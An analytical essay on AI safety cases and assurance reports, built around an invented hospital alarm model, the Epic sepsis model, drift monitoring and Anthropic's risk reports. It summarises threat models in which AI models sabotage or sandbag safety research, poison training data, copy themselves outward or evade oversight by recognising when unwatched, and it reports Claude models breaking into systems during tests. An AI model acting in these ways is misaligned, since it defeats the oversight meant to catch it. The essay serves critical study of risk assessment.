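The column of doubts is the most useful part for a reader because it lists what could overturn the conclusion. Here, the doubt about the blood analyser is serious enough that the case fails until someone resolves it.

The main claim needs all five sub-claims to hold, so an assessor can be confident in each one and still be much less confident in the main claim. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident in each and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how the doubts are related.

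*Safety Cases* (2024) gives a procedure for making a safety case for advanced AI. Developers divide the system into subsystems, such as a model together with the software that checks its output. They look for ways each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then for ways several could cause one together. They summarise the case in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that connects the claims. The hospital's assessor would also need to look at combinations, because a late blood result could delay an alarm until the night shift, when fewer nurses are there to answer it.

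The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. A developer making this argument does not need to show that its safeguards work, but the argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

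OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, makes a similar proposal for training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

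Under the guidelines, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that runs the training must reply. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every training run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it. These requirements are stricter than most of what developers publish about released models, although OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it announced them. A case for training also doesn't show whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal use and release as separate stages with their own safeguards.

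### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's risk reports are the longest public attempts at an argument of this kind. The company published a trial version in October 2025, a first full report in February 2026 and a second, of 186 pages, in August. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Section 3.3 of the policy lists the required contents, which correspond fairly closely to the five steps above.

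| Step | What Anthropic must include |
|---|---|
| Hazards | How it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess |
| Paths to harm | The threat models, meaning the specific ways in which its models might cause harm |
| Likelihood and severity | Evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves, and how well the safeguards work |
| Residual risk | The "remaining absolute risk" from each threat after safeguards, and an overall assessment |
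| Tolerance | Whether a model has crossed a threshold in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, and whether the safeguards meet the matching standard |
| Acceptance | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and why |

Anthropic must also describe its plans, any changes to safeguards since the last report, and any decisions since then to start using new models internally.

The correspondence is weakest for tolerance. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic gives no number and does not specify how strong the argument must be. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The threshold for automated research is more precise.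 A model crosses it if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

### The eight claims about misalignment

The August report covers three broad threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument on misalignment is the most formal. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

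Anthropic considers a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

Anthropic lists eight paths from misalignment to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It might hide flaws in code or poison the training data of later models. It might copy itself to outside computers or run secretly on Anthropic's own. It might undermine research at other developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic's argument then consists of eight claims, paraphrased here with the main reason for each.

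| Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to defeat oversight without leaving evidence | In tests, they are bad at hiding their reasoning and actions |
| 2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm | The misbehaviour seen so far looks like excessive effort to finish a task |
| 3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive (present across many situations) is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments and an alignment assessment gave no sign of it |
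| 4. Severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts causes little expected harm | Similar evidence, with less confidence, and the model would have to get many steps right |
| 5. Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need many attempts, and staff would probably detect one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Anthropic has less confidence here and relies more on claim 3 |
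| 7. The list of threats is good enough | Careful analysis produced no other important path |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone builds in deliberately is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people have a motive |

The claims fit together through a sum. Total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from known misalignment, from unknown pervasive misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment, plus the harm from paths missing from the list and from deliberate tampering. For each kind of misalignment that arises naturally,

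risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The product is low for a different reason in each kind of misalignment. Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument relies on limited harm and good safeguards. Pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm and might well get past the safeguards, so the argument depends almost entirely on claim 3, that it is very unlikely to exist. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies on low expected harm and safeguards.

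Claim 1 supports most of the other claims, though it isn't a term in the sum. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. The idea predates the August report, since Anthropic's February report has an appendix on the models' limited ability to reason opaquely.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four pieces of evidence. Each alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four are independent. For example, if each cut the odds to a third, together they would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. The combined reduction may be much smaller if all four assume that a misaligned model would have shown signs of misalignment.

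### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating in February 2026 was also "very low". In August, Anthropic raised it to "low".

The report contains two compatible explanations for the change. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that the claims by themselves imply that the covered risk is very low, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The incidents are one reason for the uncertainty, since the models did things that their developer had not expected and did not notice at the time.

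As thezvi also points out, the total risk could not have been "very low" anyway, because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate tampering as low and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts four threat models because it separates new chemical and biological weapons from known ones. The rating for known weapons also worsened after Anthropic disclosed a lapse in its filters, but it stayed within "low". Anthropic kept automated research at "low" with less confidence, because the models had reached the top of its best tests, so the tests could no longer measure how much further the models had improved.

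Anthropic lists four limitations of its misalignment argument, and each weakens a particular part of it:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, which would undermine claim 1 and much that depends on it.
- Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, so experience with earlier models, one of the supports for claim 3, may be a poor guide.
- Undetected evaluation awareness would weaken the alignment assessment, another support for claim 3.
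- Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would weaken claim 4.

This is a good list of doubts, but a reader cannot tell how much each one affected the rating. In thezvi's view, Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

### Words without numbers

One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in ten thousand. If these are annual risks, they add up over ten years to almost 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. Most people would want different decisions in those two cases.

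A broad label can also hide changes in risk. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the risk from its Mythos Preview model was higher than for earlier models, but it kept the same label, very low. The February and August ratings differed by one step, so someone who compared only those two could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

A developer can give its risk estimate as a range even if it has too little evidence to justify a figure as precise as 0.37 per cent. The usual objection is that nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so any figure would be a guess that looked like a measurement. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But if it wrote that it believed the risk to be between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, outsiders could disagree with it precisely, and the next report could show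 whether the estimate had risen or fallen.

### Claims that fail together

The formula for each kind of misalignment multiplies three quantities. This is valid if people take the other quantities into account when estimating each one, but they often estimate them separately. The hospital example had this problem, because the patients the model missed were also harder for nurses to spot.

Covert capabilities could cause the same problem for Anthropic, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the models have them. If they don't, the alignment assessment catches a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time, and safeguards stop 80 per cent of the harm from any that it misses. If they do, both figures fall to 10 per cent. On average, a misaligned model has an 18 per cent chance of passing the assessment, and safeguards let through 27 per cent of the harm. Multiplying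 these averages suggests that 4.9 per cent of the potential harm gets past both. The correct figure comes from working out each case separately:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 9.9 per cent

The risk is twice as large as it looked, and most of it comes from the unlikely case in which the models have covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. On claim 6, thezvi similarly objects that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and so is unlikely to have guarded against it.

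A related mistake can affect the argument for claim 4, that a misaligned model would have to get many things right. Multiplying the chances of the steps as if they were independent can make the overall chance look too low. Eight steps at 50 per cent each give only 0.4 per cent, but a model that has managed the first few has shown that it is capable, so its chances at the later ones should be higher. This general error, which commenters on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* call the "multiple stages fallacy", can make almost any event look improbable if it is divided into enough stages.

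The same caution applies to claim 5, which assumes that a model would try repeatedly and that staff would catch it at least once. Catching it is likely if every attempt has an independent chance of detection, but much less likely if the model can tell when nobody is watching. Anthropic also did not find the fourth break-in described earlier, which dated from January, until August. The other three came to light only in a later search, and thezvi asks of those three whether Anthropic is sure it would notice.

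Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to a similar inference that Anthropic made in April, when it took a clean alignment assessment as evidence that Mythos Preview had no unknown dangerous tendencies. That inference is only as good as the assessment's ability to find such tendencies. The list of threats raises the same difficulty, because it can't be checked against paths that nobody has thought of. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes one path that such a list could miss, in which misalignment spreads from model to model while the models are in use. Anthropic's report on Mythos was the only company risk report Redwood found that discussed this explicitly.

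These objections don't prove the rating wrong, and thezvi himself accepts several of the claims for current models and would also rate the overall risk as low. But the eight claims give the rating less varied support than their number suggests.

### A case written by the party that wants approval

A developer's commercial interest matters even more in a risk report than in a test score, because the people who write the report also choose which threats to consider and how to word the ratings. They can also stop looking for problems once the argument seems good enough.

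Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this would be a problem even with outside auditors. He criticizes a proposal to make companies halt development whenever auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so decisions would rest on unprincipled judgments made under strong pressure to continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He adds that a safety case for releasing one model leaves out other dangers from the company, such as the theft of its research for use elsewhere.

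Westover still wants risk assessment, but as one input to broader decisions, and he would restrict AI research now instead of waiting for better safety cases. His objection is stronger against using a safety case as the only basis for deciding whether a company may proceed than against publishing one. A written argument commits the developer to specific claims, which outsiders can challenge one by one, as thezvi did. Initially sceptical of the reports, thezvi changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

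Anthropic also replies that its own judgment is not final. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the company says that an internal team and METR, a non-profit evaluation group, reviewed the first report. They disputed some details and framing but agreed that the risk was very low. METR also reviewed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Outside review reduces the problem, but the developer still decides which argument the reviewers start from.

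### Marginal risk

Absolute risk is the harm expected from a developer's models. Marginal risk is how much those models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. For example, a company might concede that its model could help a terrorist but argue that releasing it adds little risk because the terrorist could get the same help from a rival's model.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made an absolute promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. OpenAI had allowed for a similar exception in 2025. According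 to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would still keep its own safeguards more protective.

The critics' complaint is partly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that people had made important decisions based on the old promise. A promise that lapses when competitors misbehave is also weakest when the public most needs it.

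Judging each developer by the risk it adds can also allow the total risk to exceed the tolerance. Suppose five developers each pose an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. Any four of them together pose a 3.9 per cent chance and all five pose a 4.9 per cent chance, so each adds only about one percentage point. If the tolerance is one percentage point, every developer passes, but the public faces a risk nearly five times as high.

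Marginal reasoning is also much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. It has some force for misuse because a criminal who cannot use one model may turn to another. But if Anthropic's own model sabotages Anthropic's safety research, a rival's model does not reduce the harm. The comparison also requires knowledge of other companies' safeguards, which a developer mostly lacks, whereas the invented hospital could count from its own records how many patients its nurses would miss without the model.

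Anthropic's policy partly guards against abuse of the argument. If the company finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and relies on a marginal comparison to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison is a major factor, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, whatever competitors do, so that readers who reject the marginal argument can still apply their own risk tolerance.

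## How the report is kept true after release

An assurance report describes a model at one time and in one setting, so its conclusion can become false without anyone making a mistake. For example, a new clinic near the invented hospital might take the simpler cases and leave the wards with sicker patients. The company might install a new version, or the laboratory might start reporting a blood test in different units. Doctors might begin to treat a low score as a sign that a patient can go home, a use the report excludes. A technician might switch off the message to a second nurse during repairs and forget to switch it back on.

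Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that even a flawless evaluation before release captures only one moment. They add that AI has little comparable to incident reporting in aviation or the tracking of a medicine's side effects after it goes on sale.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect a model's inputs, the relation between the inputs and the outcome, or how often the outcome occurs.

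A change in inputs may do no harm. If the hospital's patients become older on average, the invented model may do better, because in the test it caught 85 per cent of deteriorating older patients and only 70 per cent of those under 50. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is often more dangerous, since the data can look the same as before. Suppose many patients start taking a drug that slows the pulse. A normal pulse in these patients may be a warning sign, but the model would still score it as reassuring.

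A change in how often patients deteriorate affects the share of correct alarms, as in the earlier example of the quieter wards. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *f* is the share of patients who deteriorate, then

precision = *sf* ÷ [*sf* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose the hospital opens a separate unit for its sickest patients, and *f* on the general wards falls from 0.10 to 0.04. With *s* still at 0.82 and *c* at 0.90, precision falls from 48 to about 25 per cent. For every 2,000 patients, the model would raise about 66 correct alarms and 192 false ones. Nurses used to finding about half the alarms correct would find about three in four wrong, and might respond more slowly.

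The model would produce about 2.9 false alarms for each true one, still within the committee's limit of four. It would exceed the limit if *f* fell below about 3 per cent, so the report could include a validity condition that the conclusion on false alarms lapses if fewer than 3 per cent of patients deteriorate.

### The population stability index

Analysts often summarise a shift in a model's scores with the population stability index. They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of patients in each band at the time of the assessment, *e*, with the share now, *a*. The index is the sum over all bands of

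(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here is an invented example with three bands.

| Scores | Share at assessment (*e*) | Share now (*a*) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.24. By the usual convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means the change should be examined more closely, and a higher value means a major shift. This result is just below the threshold for a major shift, even though twice as many patients now have high scores.

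The cut-offs are a rule of thumb from credit scoring with a weak basis, and they don't depend on the number of patients. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bands and 100 patients in each sample, that average is 0.18, so a small ward would often seem to have drifted when it had not. With three bands and 10,000 patients in each sample, it is 0.0004, so an index of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real change even though it is below the cut-offs.

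The index also has the same value whichever way the scores move, so it would be 0.24 if the patients had become healthier by the same amount. It doesn't directly measure the relation between inputs and outcome either. A hospital would do better to use its own records to work out how large a shift would violate one of its criteria, and to set its cut-off there.

### Late outcomes and alarms that change them

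The index is popular partly because it can be calculated without outcome data. To measure sensitivity, the hospital has to find out which patients deteriorated, and in many uses outcome data come late or never. A bank may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists missing outcome data among the main barriers to monitoring.

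The hospital learns its outcomes within a day, but the alarms are meant to change those outcomes. Suppose the nurses' response prevents deterioration in half of the 164 patients for whom the model raised a correct alarm in the test. The records would then show only 118 deteriorating patients, 82 of them with alarms. Measured sensitivity would fall from 82 to 69 per cent, and precision from 48 to 24 per cent. The model would appear to be failing even though its alarms were helping patients. If the company then retrained the model on these records, the new version would tend to give low scores to patients like the 82 who avoided deterioration only because nurses responded.

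The opposite error can also occur, making a model look more accurate than it is. If the definition of an illness includes the tests that doctors order for it, an alarm can be counted as correct partly because it prompted a doctor to order those tests.

Before launch, the hospital can avoid both problems by running the model without showing doctors its alarms. After launch, it could withhold a random sample of alarms, but few doctors would agree to that. It could also ask doctors to review a sample of cases and judge what would have happened without treatment, but this is slow and partly guesswork.

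### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had to deal with these problems in a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

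Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

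Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in 38 identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

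Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that using antibiotics as an input may also have contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

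Other hospitals had similar results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Over a six-hour window, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent, and 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and got an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

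Not every Epic model fell short. Patel and colleagues also pooled studies of Epic's deterioration index, a real counterpart of the invented hospital model. The pooled AUC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. But individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a figure that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular hospital.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the untuned version silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a locally trained version silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in another health system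 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

| Study of version 2 | AUC with one score per patient | AUC with every score counted | Correct alarms, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (12 hours ahead) | 13 to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 (8 hours ahead) | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 (8 hours ahead) | 11.4% |

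The second version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same patients. They measured an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and their results for version 2 are consistent with Epic's stated 0.83 to 0.86. But they left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on those early scores. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

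The gap between the first two columns of results matters to nurses. An analysis with one score per patient uses the highest score, so twenty false alarms for the same patient count as one. When Tuttle and colleagues counted every score, only 4 per cent of alarms were correct. They also simulated muting, in which an alarm silences further alarms for eight hours, and the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital that mutes alarms to reduce the burden on staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend, should therefore test the model with muting switched on.

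Dutta and colleagues checked performance every week for five and a half months and detected no drift. But the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, so a hospital that changed its definition halfway through could mistake the resulting change in AUC for drift. The AUC was also lower for patients admitted through the emergency department, at 0.75 compared with 0.89 overall. Most people in the study went home from that department without being admitted, and very few of those who went home had sepsis, so the overall figure is a poor guide for a committee approving a model for its wards.

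These studies mostly compare Epic's figures with results at other hospitals, so they cannot show how much of version 1's shortfall came from changes after 2015. The cause would have made little difference to a hospital that relied on the stated figures.

### Triggers for a new assessment

Someone has to watch for such problems and decide when they are serious enough to act on. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort the results into six kinds of monitoring. They focused mainly on generative AI, but the categories also suit the hospital model. The triggers in this table are invented examples for that model.

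| Kind of monitoring | What the hospital watches | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of deteriorating patients with an alarm | Below 76 per cent in any month |
| Operational | How long alerts take to reach a nurse | More than 1 per cent take over five minutes |
| Human factors | Unanswered alarms, and how often nurses make their rounds | More than 8 per cent unanswered, or fewer rounds |
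| Security | Changes to the alert settings | Any change that nobody approved |
| Compliance | Where and for what purpose staff use the scores | Any excluded use, such as deciding who goes home |
| Large-scale impacts | Deaths and intensive care admissions at every hospital with the model | A rise that the hospitals cannot explain |

Rao and colleagues mostly document problems and do not recommend thresholds. Practitioners told NIST that they lacked baselines, that their logs were scattered across systems, and that monitoring was expensive and could intrude on users' privacy. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

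The hospital can work out a sensible trigger for the first row. About 333 patients deteriorate each month. If true sensitivity stays at 82 per cent, chance will still put the measured figure below 80 per cent about one month in six, so a trigger at 80 per cent would cause about two needless assessments a year. A trigger at 76 per cent would almost never cause one. It would almost certainly detect a fall to 70 per cent, as happened with the new blood analyser, in the first month, but would take about five months on average to detect a fall to 78 per cent. The hospital could use both levels, with a quick check of the data below 80 per cent and a new assessment below 76 per cent. It would also need the case reviews described earlier, because successful alarms reduce the measured figure.

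The report should state what happens when a condition fails. Usually only part of the conclusion needs to lapse. For example, a change to the laboratory feed casts doubt on the detection rate, but not on whether alerts reach the nurses' phones.

### Versions, incidents and retirement

When an assessor revises a report, the old version should remain available with a list of the changes, so that readers can see what they relied on before. METR (2026) did this with its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It expected Anthropic to change that section, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised to update the review again if the public version contained other changes that materially affected its opinion.

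Readers also need a coverage date, which tells them how recent the report's evidence is. Anthropic (2025) based its pilot report, published in October, largely on evidence up to 20 August. Someone who read it in late November could see that it did not cover the previous three months.

An incident log links events on the wards to claims in the report. Each entry should give the date, the model version, what happened, whether anyone was harmed and which claim the event casts doubt on. The log should also include near misses, such as an alert that the first nurse missed and the second one answered. The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. NIST's examples range from help with building a biological weapon to hallucinations and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. NIST plans to begin with attacks on AI systems, for which it can adapt existing cybersecurity guidance.

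An expiry date protects readers from changes that nobody thought to list as conditions. The hospital also needs a plan for retiring the model, because people keep using old software. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025, almost three years after version 2 came out. Switching a model off can be hard once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side but couldn't, because the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients. The invented hospital should therefore practise working without its model, and tell everyone who holds a copy of the report when it retires the model.

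### Updates planned in advance

If the conclusion stopped applying with every new version, the hospital would need a full assessment after each small repair, and the company might delay repairs to avoid one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan to avoid a similar problem. The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and issued a newer version in August 2025.

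According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Other changes may still require a new application.

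For the invented model, the company might plan to retrain on the hospital's records every six months, keeping the same inputs and patient group. It would release a new version only if the version met both of the committee's criteria on patients whose records were not used in training. Extending the model to maternity wards would fall outside the plan. An assessor could write the same terms into the assurance report, so that its conclusion would still apply after an update made under the plan, but not after any other update.

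Small losses can add up under such a plan. If the plan allows each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 82 to 72 per cent without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore require the company to compare each version with the fixed criteria or with the version the assessor first examined. The company also needs new test patients each time, so that it does not tune the model to one test.

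### Eleven months without filters

A safeguard can stop working without any change to the model. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its filters against help with biological weapons in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out dangerous ones.

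The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing from these platforms reached the people who review suspicious exchanges.

Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased the risk to the public. This is fairly reassuring, although a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would have helped show how many dangerous ones the search missed.

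The lapse also made Anthropic's February report wrong. When Anthropic published it, the filters had been off for about nine months, and the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", a change that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also notes, but by then anyone who relied on the original rating had done so for six months. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the record, and it says other faults of this kind are now more likely than it had thought.

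Anthropic could have found the fault within days by regularly sending a harmless test message, one the filters were supposed to block, through every route to its models. The first answer would have revealed the gap. The filters also blocked none of the contractors' roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, which was itself a clue. The invented hospital faces the same danger on a smaller scale. A ward where the alerts have failed looks the same as a ward where everyone is well, so the software should send a test alert on every shift.

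The Next Web also reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but readers who compare reports over time need to see results under both wordings, because a model could become more dangerous and still stay below the new threshold.

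### Continuously updated assurance

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose replacing periodic reports with a continuously updated status. They argue that auditors who work from documents cannot keep up with AI agents that appear, act and disappear within minutes. They borrow the idea of posture from cybersecurity, where software constantly checks whether an organisation's defences are working. Each claim about an AI system would have automatic pass-or-fail checks, and software would combine the results into a status for the claim, then the system, and then the whole organisation.

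Checks like these could have caught the filter lapse much sooner than a report every six months. But the evidence for the proposal is thin. Lupo and colleagues compared it with thirteen existing frameworks on a benchmark they designed, and it reached the level they call "posture-ready". They also worked through one example, matching the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Neither exercise shows that an organisation with a live status finds more faults or finds them earlier.

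The way the software combines results also matters. Suppose a system has 100 independent checks, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing by mistake on any day. If a single failure turns the whole status red, it will be red on 63 per cent of days when nothing is wrong, and staff will learn to ignore it. If the rule tolerates a few failures, one of them may be a real problem. A check that returns no result should count as a failure. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters also stopped the logs, so a status based on those logs could have stayed green while the filters were off.

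Some claims can't be checked automatically. Software can confirm that the invented hospital is still running version 3.1 and that a test alert reached every ward, but a person has to judge whether nurses have come to trust the model too much, or whether a new use is close enough to the approved ones. It makes more sense to automate the checks on the validity conditions and leave the conclusion to the assessor. If a check failed or stopped returning results, the software would notify the committee that the affected part of the conclusion had lapsed, and the assessor would decide whether to restore it.

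## How outsiders check a report

An outside assessor who has only the published report can check its arithmetic and reasoning. In the invented hospital example, the assessor could recalculate the 82 per cent detection rate from the table of counts, but could not tell whether the company had left difficult patients out of the table. If the assessor could also run the model, they could test it on new patients. The company's internal records might reveal tests it ran but did not report, and interviews with engineers might reveal problems that nobody wrote down.

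An assessor with deeper access has to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues rank audits of the most capable models on this basis.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Access and methods | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor could miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | How that system behaves | Risks elsewhere in the company, and false or incomplete information | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point |
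| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Careful deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
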